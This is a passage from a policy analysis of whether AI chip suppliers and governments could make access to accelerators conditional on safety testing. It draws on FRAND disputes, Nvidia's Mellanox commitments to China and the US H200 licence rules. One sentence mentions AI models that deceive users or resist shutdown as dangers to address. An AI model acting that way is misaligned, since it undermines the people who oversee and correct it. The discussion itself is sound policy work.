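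The "willing licensee" test would also measure a developer's cooperation better than its safety. In a patent dispute, the owner has what it wanted once a willing licensee pays. But a developer might answer every letter on time, pay for the safety tests and then fail them, so the contract would need a separate rule for failure.

### How uncertain a fair price is

*Unwired Planet v Huawei* was the first case in which an English court set a FRAND royalty. Unwired Planet, which had acquired its patents from Ericsson, sued in March 2014. It first asked for 0.2% of the price of each 4G phone, but had lowered this to 0.13% by the trial, or roughly 50 cents on a $400 phone. Huawei, which preferred a licence for Britain alone, argued for about 0.06%, or roughly 25 cents. In April 2017 the judge chose a benchmark of 0.062% and adjusted it for different countries. The UK Supreme Court upheld the decision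 in August 2020, more than six years after the case began, and confirmed that English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence.

The sums in *Optis v Apple* were much further apart. The case concerned Optis's patents on 4G and other mobile standards, and Optis also sued in Texas over its American patents. The table lists the main figures from the UK Supreme Court. It also gives the highest sum Optis argued for at the London trial, taken from RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case* (2025).

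| Year | Amount | Who chose it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $35 million | Apple, in a written offer | Optis didn't accept |
| 2020 | $506.2 million | First Texas jury | The trial judge cancelled it because it wasn't on a FRAND basis |
| 2021 | $300 million | Second Texas jury | A US appeal court cancelled it in 2025 |
| 2022 | Up to $7.4 billion | Optis, at the London trial | The court rejected it |
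| 2023 | $56.43 million plus interest | High Court in London | UK Supreme Court set it aside in 2026 |
| 2025 | $502 million plus interest | Court of Appeal in London | UK Supreme Court set it aside in 2026 |
| 2026 | Nothing | Third Texas jury, which found no infringement | The judge entered judgment for Apple |

The Texas juries considered only five American patents, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the worldwide sums from London. But the two London courts priced the same licence, and the Court of Appeal's figure was almost nine times the High Court's. The High Court judge had rejected both companies' expert evidence and invented his own method. The Court of Appeal based its figure of $0.15 a phone on the existing licences most like the one Apple needed, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*.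 The royalty depends heavily on which licences a judge considers similar, and on whether they charge a percentage of the price or a fixed sum per phone, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Pendulum Swings Back*.

On 2 December 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected both London figures (McDermott, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*, 2026). It held that the Court of Appeal was wrong to rely on a licence between Optis and Google. It also held that if several royalties would be FRAND, the patent owner isn't entitled to the highest (Claims Journal, *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis*, 2026). The judges called the valuation "inherently, both detailed and imprecise" (Inquisitr, *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee*, 2026) and sent the case back to the High Court to redo the calculation.

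Optis and Apple began negotiating in early 2017, and Optis sued in February 2019. Nearly eight years later, they still have no price for a licence that runs only from 2013 to 2027.

AI chips change much faster than that. While Optis's case was in the courts, Nvidia released three generations of data-centre chips, Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and it now aims to release a new one every year. At this pace, the rule for the period before judgment would matter more than the judgment. If a supplier had to keep delivering while a buyer contested a safety condition, the condition would never affect the chips in dispute. If the supplier could stop delivering, the buyer would fall several generations behind before it could win.

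A dispute over a safety condition should be quicker if the condition is simple. A tribunal can find out within weeks whether an outside laboratory tested a model before release, without comparing dozens of confidential licences. But if the contract required an "adequate" safety framework or "reasonable" precautions, the experts would probably disagree about as much as they did over Optis's patents.

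### What a safety scheme could borrow

Secrecy caused much of the trouble in *Optis v Apple*. The industry has no public price list, so Apple and Optis each had to disclose 19 licence agreements for the court to compare. A supplier would avoid this problem if it published its safety condition and its reasons for any exception.

The contract should also name one tribunal, with technical experts and short deadlines. ETSI leaves disputes to national courts, so Apple and Optis ended up litigating in London and Texas at the same time. An arbitration panel would be faster, although it couldn't stop a competition authority from opening its own case.

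The FRAND promise is much harder to copy. The Court of Appeal's *Optis v Apple* (2025) explains that English courts can set the terms of a licence because the patent owner's promise to ETSI is a contract. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia have given AI developers no comparable promise. They became indispensable without needing their technology included in a standard, so no standards body could ask them for such a promise. A developer that disliked a safety condition would have to show that the condition broke competition law, which is a harder claim to win, rather than ask a judge for fairer terms.

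A recent ruling slightly extends the reach of a FRAND promise, but not to these suppliers. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court allowed Tesla to challenge the royalties of Avanci, which licenses many owners' patents as a package (date from 8 New Square, *Tesla v Interdigital and Avanci*, 2026). Avanci had promised nothing to a standards body, according to Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital*, but the owners of essential patents in such a package have. If ASML promised FRAND terms and appointed a separate company to run its safety tests, a buyer might be able to challenge that company's terms with a similar argument.

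ASML would first need a reason to make a FRAND promise. Patent owners make theirs in exchange for a guaranteed market, which ASML already has. A regulator can require FRAND terms as a condition of approving a merger, as happened with Cymer, and a government could ask for them in return for subsidies. In either case, AI developers should be able to enforce the promise even though they aren't parties to it, just as phone makers can enforce a patent owner's promise to ETSI. Otherwise, a developer couldn't challenge a safety condition that ASML had set several contracts up the supply chain.

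## Nvidia and Mellanox: a FRAND supply duty meets export controls

Nvidia owes its Chinese customers a FRAND duty that it accepted in 2020 to win approval for its merger with Mellanox. Two years later, the United States began forbidding some of the sales that the duty covers. China's competition authority, SAMR, has since made a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke its promises. A supplier with a safety condition could face the same conflict if one country told it to refuse certain buyers and another told it to serve them.

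### Why Nvidia needed China's approval

In March 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy the Israeli company Mellanox for $6.9 billion. Mellanox made the network equipment that lets thousands of processors in a data centre work together, which training a large AI model requires. Foreign companies need approval from SAMR, China's market regulator, for a merger if they do enough business in China and worldwide, according to 倪's *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*. Mellanox's customers included the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia also knew that SAMR could stop a deal, since Qualcomm had given up on buying the chipmaker NXP in 2018 after a Chinese review of about 18 months.

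The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2019, as Cleary Gottlieb's *NVIDIA Receives Unconditional Phase 1 Clearance for Mellanox Acquisition* (2019) announced. SAMR took almost a year. It relied on these market shares, which the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) lists:

| Product | Seller | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
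| Private network interconnection equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

SAMR feared that Nvidia would make customers who needed its accelerators buy Mellanox's network equipment too, and refuse to supply them if they objected. Nvidia could also make its products work badly with those of other companies, or exploit confidential information that rivals had to share to make their equipment compatible. SAMR wasn't worried about losing competition between Nvidia and Mellanox, because they sold different products. According to Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020), an executive at a cloud company was less concerned about forced bundles because both companies' products were selling well anyway. But the executive called Nvidia an aggressive negotiator and expected the purchase to make it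 a tougher one.

### What Nvidia promised

SAMR approved the purchase on 16 April 2020 with seven conditions and kept two of them secret. Conventus Law (2020) summarises the five public ones:

1. Nvidia may not force Chinese customers to buy accelerators and network equipment together, or attach other unreasonable conditions to a sale. It may not give customers who buy only one of the products worse prices, service or software.
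2. Nvidia must keep supplying both products to China, with related software and accessories, on FRAND terms.
3. Nvidia's accelerators must keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's network equipment with other companies' accelerators.
4. Nvidia must continue Mellanox's open-source commitment for the software that processors use to communicate over its equipment.
5. Nvidia must protect the confidential information of other companies that make accelerators and network equipment.

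The fifth condition required Nvidia to sign confidentiality agreements with those companies, store their information separately and train its staff. Nvidia also had to keep its accelerator and network teams apart, which Akin Gump thought came close to making Mellanox an independent business. The arrangement resembles the firewall that South Korea required when ASML bought Cymer.

Of the merger conditions, the FRAND condition matters most for a safety condition. The lawyers Bai, Man and Yan (2022) describe its requirements in *An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China*. Nvidia had to honour its existing contracts and keep its service at least as good as before the merger. It couldn't refuse, restrict or delay supply, or impose "other unreasonable terms". It also couldn't discriminate on price, delivery or after-sales service. According to the lawyers, SAMR generally judges whether terms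 are FRAND by comparing them with the terms customers had before the merger and the terms other customers get, while the European Commission more often compares how the merged company treats outside customers with how it treats its own businesses.

Nvidia also had to let customers, distributors and computer makers buy and store a year's supply of both products. According to Akin Gump, this was the first time SAMR had required a merging company to let its customers stockpile. The firm believed that SAMR imposed both this condition and the open-source one partly to prepare for tighter US export rules. Caixin reported a similar fear at the time, that Washington might restrict sales of Mellanox's equipment once an American company owned it. Although people on both sides expected the conflict, none of the public conditions appears to make an exception for sales that US law forbids.

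A right to stockpile would weaken any safety condition that relied on withholding chips. A developer with a year's supply in storage could ignore the threat of being cut off for about a year, which is roughly how long Nvidia takes to release a new generation.

After six years, Nvidia may ask SAMR to remove the conditions, though lawyers often describe them as simply lasting six years. SAMR then decides based on competition in the market, and Nvidia must keep complying until SAMR agrees, according to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025). The conditions that SAMR set the same month on a merger between two other chip companies, Infineon and Cypress, expire automatically after five years.

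### How American rules got in the way

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. Nvidia made modified versions that met the new limits, and a year later the United States restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government required a licence even for the H20, which led Nvidia to announce a $5.5 billion charge. The government relented in July in return for a share of the revenue, according to *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (Kahn, 2025).

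Nvidia followed American law, since breaking export rules can be a crime. SAMR opened its investigation in December 2024, days after the United States tightened its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools. On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced that Nvidia had violated China's competition law and the 2020 decision, and said it would investigate further (Xinhua, *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations*, 2025). American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid that week.

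A month after the finding, D'Agostino (2025) noted in *Nvidia Antitrust Violation Finding In China Signals Rising Global Enforcement Risks* that SAMR had not specified which condition Nvidia broke. Nvidia has told investors that the finding concerns its compliance with US export controls. In an August 2025 filing, it had already warned that Chinese officials were asking whether such compliance discriminated against Chinese customers, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia has an interest in this explanation because it makes the company look like a victim of a trade dispute rather than a company that bullied its customers. But the explanation is plausible, since selling weaker chips in China is the most obvious way Nvidia has treated customers there worse since 2020.

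Nvidia could argue that it didn't discriminate because it sold the same H20 to all its Chinese customers. That holds if SAMR compares those customers with each other, but plainly fails if it compares them with American customers. The published condition doesn't seem to settle which comparison applies. Even if Nvidia won that argument, it would still have restricted supply, which the FRAND condition prohibits separately.

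China's own conduct makes it hard to believe that access to chips was SAMR's only concern. By May 2026 the United States had cleared sales of the more powerful H200 to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). China had also told publicly owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic makers. Kahn reports that analysts saw the finding as a source of leverage in the trade talks, and they are probably right. A broad FRAND duty gives an authority legal grounds to open a case whenever relations between two governments get worse, and the supplier cannot control the timing.

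### Where the case stands

SAMR had announced no final findings by early December 2026, according to *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It is unclear whether SAMR is still working on the case or has quietly paused it. The conditions remain in force, though Nvidia has been able to ask for their removal since April. It would have a reasonable argument, because its share of accelerators in China fell from at least 95% in SAMR's 2020 figures to an estimated 54% in 2025, but the unresolved finding would count against it.

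Kahn puts the possible fine at 1% to 5% of Nvidia's sales in China in the previous year, while D'Agostino puts it at up to 10%. China provided nearly 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the finding, so even a 10% fine would have cost Nvidia only about 1.3% of its total revenue. A later fine could be even smaller and pose little threat, because Nvidia's May 2026 forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

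SAMR can also order Nvidia to change how it does business. D'Agostino says SAMR could order the company to sell assets, which would be far more serious if they included Mellanox, though China would struggle to enforce such an order against an American company with engineers in Israel. Nvidia could ask SAMR to reconsider a final decision and then challenge it in a Chinese court. D'Agostino thinks Nvidia is more likely to cooperate and try to narrow the finding, and notes that most multinationals in this position settle, as Qualcomm did with China in 2015.

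The secret conditions became a political issue in the United States in December 2026. On 2 December Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to the leaders of two House committees, who released the transcript five days later (Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026)). Teter said that Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, a concession to China that is redacted in the documents. He believed that Chinese regulators feared losing access to Mellanox's technology if the work moved to the United States, and said that Nvidia had planned to keep it in Israel anyway, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026).

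John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, described the concession as a promise not to move "key technology back to the United States" (EconoTimes, *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*). Before the transcript came out, Reuters couldn't establish whether the promise was one of SAMR's two secret conditions (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). Teter's mention of a redaction suggests that it was.

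CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) makes the more serious allegation that a secret agreement from 2020 helped state-controlled companies get around US export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. It cites Chinese corporate and government filings, and also reports that Nvidia didn't tell investors about the agreement for more than three years. Keeping engineers in Israel would not obviously have helped those companies get around the controls, so the report may concern other terms.

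Even on Teter's account, the promise might have limited what the US government could control. In 2020 an American semiconductor expert told Caixin that Mellanox's products might escape US restrictions because the company developed them in Israel. If one country can get a supplier to keep its engineering abroad, another may later find it harder to impose a safety condition on that supplier.

The secrecy would also be a problem for a safety condition, because buyers could reasonably doubt that a supplier treated them all alike if it had made undisclosed promises to one government.

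### Whether equal treatment would be enough

Suppose Nvidia, with the US government's support, requires every buyer that trains frontier models to let an approved laboratory test those models before release. A Chinese developer refuses, Nvidia stops deliveries, and the developer complains to SAMR that Nvidia has refused to supply it. Nvidia replies that the same rule applies to every buyer worldwide.

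This is a better defence than any Nvidia has for complying with export controls. Those controls single out China, and a Chinese customer can do nothing to escape them. The testing rule would also apply to OpenAI, and the Chinese developer could get its chips by accepting the test. If the FRAND duty prohibited only discrimination, Nvidia would have a strong case.

But the duty also prohibits refusals, delays and unreasonable terms. SAMR could call a safety-testing rule an unreasonable condition even if Nvidia applied it worldwide, just as it would still call it tying if Nvidia made every customer in the world buy Mellanox equipment with its accelerators. The rule would also count against Nvidia if SAMR compared its terms with those from before the merger, when no customer had to submit to safety tests.

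Higher prices or later delivery for buyers who refuse testing wouldn't avoid the problem. In Europe, a small surcharge would be easier to defend than a late delivery, but the Chinese duty expressly covers both price and delivery. Nvidia would have to show that these buyers are in a different position from those who accept testing, and it would face the same objection as ASML, that it had created the difference itself.

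SAMR could also object to the choice of laboratories. If all the approved laboratories were American or British, an American developer could have its model tested at home, while a Chinese developer would have to show an unreleased model to a foreign laboratory. Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are a security risk, after discussions in the United States about building kill switches into them. They would probably be at least as suspicious of a foreign laboratory, and American officials would be too in their place.

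Nvidia could reduce this objection by approving laboratories in several countries, including China, as long as they all ran the same published tests. But American lawmakers might not trust results from a Chinese laboratory, and Nvidia would need some support in Washington to keep the condition. A laboratory in a third country that both governments trust might be the best compromise, though it isn't obvious which country that would be.

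Another solution is to write an exception into the duty from the start. When SAMR approved the car-parts maker ZF's purchase of Wabco in 2020, it let the merged company reject Chinese customers' requests to develop new products if it had a valid justification. A chip company that needed SAMR's approval could ask for a similar right to turn away buyers who failed a published safety standard. It would have to ask before the merger, when SAMR also has the most power to demand something in return. Bai and colleagues note that SAMR may use FRAND conditions to protect China's economic development as well as competition. When AMD bought the chip designer Xilinx, for example, it had to maintain its spending on research in China.

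Without such an exception, a disagreement could last a long time. SAMR usually relies on outside trustees, mostly law and accounting firms, to monitor these promises. Bai and colleagues consider them poorly equipped to judge whether supply terms are reasonable in an industry like semiconductors. The trustees would know even less about testing AI models. European merger decisions often provide for fast arbitration or an independent expert, but SAMR has no established procedure for customers' complaints. Its investigation of Nvidia has already lasted two years.

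The case also suggests that a government order may not protect a supplier abroad. Nvidia had an order from the US government, but if its account of the finding is correct, SAMR didn't accept that as an excuse. An American or Dutch law requiring safety tests would therefore give a supplier a good defense at home but perhaps none in China.

Other suppliers have the same problem. To buy Xilinx in 2022, AMD, the other leading designer of AI accelerators, promised to supply China with accelerators on FRAND terms, at prices no less favourable than before. When SK hynix took over Intel's flash-storage business, it accepted a duty to supply all its products to China on FRAND terms, even though SAMR's concerns were only about two kinds of storage drive. Read literally, that duty could extend to high-bandwidth memory. Seven of the ten conditional approvals that SAMR published between January 2020 and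 February 2022 included FRAND duties, and six of those seven involved semiconductors. Before backing a safety condition, a government would need to ask each supplier what it had promised in past mergers, including any secret promises.

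## The H200 licences: a government sets price, quantity and security terms

While China was investigating whether Nvidia had broken its FRAND promises, the United States set its own terms for Nvidia's sales to China. Since January 2026, it has let companies sell the H200, an older but still powerful AI accelerator, to approved Chinese buyers under conditions on price, quantity and security. This is the most complete working example of conditional access to AI chips. The US government writes the terms, but Nvidia and its competitor AMD have to carry them out, partly by collecting information and promises from their customers.

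### Fifteen per cent of sales

The scheme grew out of an informal bargain. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD sell its MI308 in China if the companies gave the US government 15% of the revenue. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he wanted Nvidia's chief executive "to pay us as a country something".

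Days later, the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details, according to Fortune (2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that an official at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, said the licences didn't mention the payment.

Critics worried about what the price implied for allies that had limited their own sales to China at Washington's request. In *Nvidia and AMD’s ‘special treatment’ from Trump* (Gordon, 2025), Mario Morales, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked why other companies shouldn't get the same treatment if Nvidia and AMD had "paid to play". A safety condition that buyers could pay to avoid would raise the same question, because a supplier that sells exemptions can hardly argue that the danger is serious.

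### What the seller has to certify

On 8 December 2025 Trump extended the arrangement to the H200 and raised the share to 25% (Covington, 2026). The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the licensing half of the deal law on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed it would deny any application to sell such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case when the chip falls below two limits and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

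Total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes, must be below 21,000. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but Nvidia's leading chips don't.

The seller must certify that the exports won't delay any US order for its advanced chips, and that making chips for China won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. Its total sales of the product to China can't exceed 50% of its total sales for use in the United States, measured by processing performance. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for American use, for example, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, couldn't qualify because it would have no US sales.

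The promise about foundry capacity is difficult to make honestly in a shortage. TSMC makes the H200 with the same processes as Nvidia's newer chips, according to Dong, and has little capacity to spare. Almost any extra H200 could therefore displace a chip that an American customer wanted. BIS says it will routinely check sellers' certifications, but to do so it would have to judge what TSMC would have made otherwise.

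An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the transaction beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. A safety scheme could copy most of this design, although buyers elsewhere would probably object to an American monopoly on testing. The laboratory tests only the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says the testing will verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm the technical specifications.

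The remaining terms concern the buyer. The seller must confirm that the chips aren't for military users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

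One term applies to AI models trained on the chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips may not pass on such a model's weights to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The term works much like a flow-down clause, since BIS regulates the seller, the seller must verify that the cloud company complies, and the cloud company must control what its customers do.

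### How the tariff collects the money

The January rule doesn't mention the 25% payment. Trump imposed it separately as an import tariff on 14 January, under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The two measures fit together as follows:

1. TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia ships it to the United States, because the new policy covers only exports from there and the laboratory must test it there.
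3. Nvidia pays a tariff of 25% of the chip's value when it enters the country.
4. The laboratory tests a sample from the shipment and certifies the result.
5. Nvidia exports the chip to the Chinese buyer under its licence.

The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumers and public bodies, among other uses. It could still apply to chips that pass through the United States on their way to an ally, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

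At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, the tariff could reach $7,500 per chip, while a 5% surcharge on ASML's machines would add only about $5. A price term therefore has much more force when applied to the finished accelerator. But every Chinese buyer faces the same tariff, regardless of how the buyer behaves. Nvidia also warned that it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the earlier 15% charge, in which case buyers would have noticed little. To reward safety, the government would need to charge less for chips going to buyers that accepted tests, and the seller would need to pass on the saving.

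The table sorts the terms by their main purpose.

| Term | Main purpose | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff | Revenue | Seller pays on import |
| No delay to US orders and no diversion of foundry capacity | Supply priority | Seller certifies |
| Sales to China capped at 50% of US sales | Supply priority | Seller provides figures |
| Limits on chip performance | Security | Seller reports specifications |
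| Test of the chip in an American laboratory | Security | Seller hires the laboratory |
| No military or weapons use | Security | Seller confirms, buyer complies |
| Customer screening and list of remote users | Security | Buyer informs seller, seller informs BIS |
| Limits on sharing model weights | Security | Cloud company complies, seller verifies |
| Physical security | Security | Buyer protects the chips, seller describes how |

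Some terms serve two purposes. BIS says the conditions should also keep China's computing capability below America's, and the laboratory test brings the chips to where the government can tax them.

The rule restricts who may use the chips and who may receive the weights, but none of its terms requires a buyer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, limit what it can do or publish a safety framework. A civilian company in Shanghai could meet every condition and still train a model that gives good advice on making a virus more infectious, then offer it to the public.

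### Chips approved and chips delivered

The best figures on approvals come from licence records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026 using a power in the export control law. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

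News reports give several different totals, but most are based on these records. The exact total is 879,868 approved chips from Nvidia and AMD combined, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), rounds this up to nearly 900,000. The records show approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. These figures are more reliable than an estimate of up to 100,000 chips for each company, which appeared in August before Mast published the records.

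Far fewer chips arrived. According to Mayer Brown, Chinese customs stopped clearing H200s in January, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By July, BIS had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). That month, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

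China began to relent in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. But China was issuing import licences case by case, and each company had to keep most of its US-approved chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That meant putting them in Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

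Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, about 9% of the number approved. This comparison is rough because Nvidia's price may differ and the approvals include AMD's chips. Even so, judging the scheme by its approvals would greatly overestimate how many buyers had come under its terms.

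The approvals also exposed a disagreement within the US government about who is a safe customer. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approval, though all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr notes that the department added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared them. The January rule excludes military users under the Commerce Department's own definitions and does not mention the Defense Department's list, so Commerce could approve a company that the Defense Department considers suspect. A safety condition would need a single definition of a safe buyer and one authority to apply it.

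### Closing the rental route

A Chinese developer that couldn't buy an H200 could rent one in Malaysia. Gordon reported that Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at a consultancy, called this a "gaping loophole" in August 2025 and saw no sign that the Commerce Department was preparing to close it.

The department acted fifteen months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the rule applies from roughly 750 H200s, far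 fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

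The restriction continues to apply after the chip is sold. A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with Nvidia. A private supplier would struggle to achieve this, because a contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. That is a strong reason to prefer a licence to a flow-down clause, provided officials can find out who is using the chips.

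The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but apparently didn't write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS may well disagree with the rule, since it publicly credited the text to others, but the announcement doesn't explain why they wrote it.

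### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The price is the scheme's weakest part legally. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS bases its rules, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export licence application. The 15% payment looked very much like such a fee. The 25% tariff is harder to challenge because the government collects it at customs under a different law.

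Dong, a lawyer at a non-profit that litigates on the safety of technology, argues that this only changes where the money is collected. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says only that the words "in connection with" could cover a charge under another law, and that no court appeared to have interpreted them. The government's best reply is that the tariff and the licence don't always apply to the same chips. A chip made in the United States could go to China without the tariff, and a chip imported for some unlisted domestic use might be subject to it.

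The tariff also has to satisfy the 1962 law, which allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product. The government justified the tariff by citing America's dependence on foreign chips, but exempted nearly all the chips that Americans use. Most of the taxed chips enter the country only because the government requires them to be tested in the US. This makes the official reason hard to believe, although courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under this law.

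Another problem is that the US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports. The Supreme Court has applied this ban to charges closely tied to exporting, such as a tax on insuring export cargoes. In 1998 it struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had approved it and called it a "user fee", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. The H20 went to China from Taiwan, so the ban may not have covered the 15% payment. Sending the H200 through the United States gave the government a reason to call its charge an import tariff, but it also made the chip an American export.

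Dong's argument seems stronger, particularly on the licence fee, but a court may never hear it. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could respond by refusing the licences. Two shareholders sued Nvidia in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see its records. Dong suggests other claimants, including American developers whose Chinese rivals would get better chips and customers who would wait longer for their chips. They would have to show that the licences harmed them, which is difficult when so few chips have reached China.

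These objections matter for any plan to fund safety work from chip sales. The United States couldn't put a 10% levy on exported accelerators and spend it on testing models, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports whatever the money is for. It could charge exporters for a service if the amount closely matched their use of it, but the 2018 law bars any such charge in connection with a licence application. It would be simpler for the buyer or seller to pay an independent laboratory directly, as sellers already do for the chip tests.

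### Whether export law would allow a safety condition

A condition that raised no money would avoid most of these problems. For example, BIS could amend the January rule to require any buyer that trains frontier models to have an approved laboratory test them for specified dangers. It is unclear whether AI safety is a permissible reason for BIS to impose such a requirement.

The 2018 law aims to restrict exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. It covers products with both civilian and military uses, and counts terrorism and weapons of mass destruction among the uses of concern. The dangers BIS lists in the November rule include using advanced AI to develop such weapons and carry out cyberattacks. A safety laboratory would test for many of the same abilities. BIS could therefore make a good case for requiring tests of whether a model helps people build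 biological weapons or break into computer networks.

Other safety concerns fit less well. A model that deceives its users or resists shutdown is dangerous, but it doesn't obviously add to a country's military potential. BIS could instead rely on foreign policy, a looser ground that both rules also cite, especially if the United States had agreed international safety standards with its allies. A condition about unfair treatment of job applicants would probably go too far.

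The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer to such a condition in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. It also placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS intended the most advanced models and large clusters of chips to go to buyers and countries willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations."

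Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights. In 2025, BIS believed that the law let it make access conditional on good conduct and regulate models directly, but no court tested that belief. The safeguards seem to have been meant mainly to keep chips and weights from unauthorised users.

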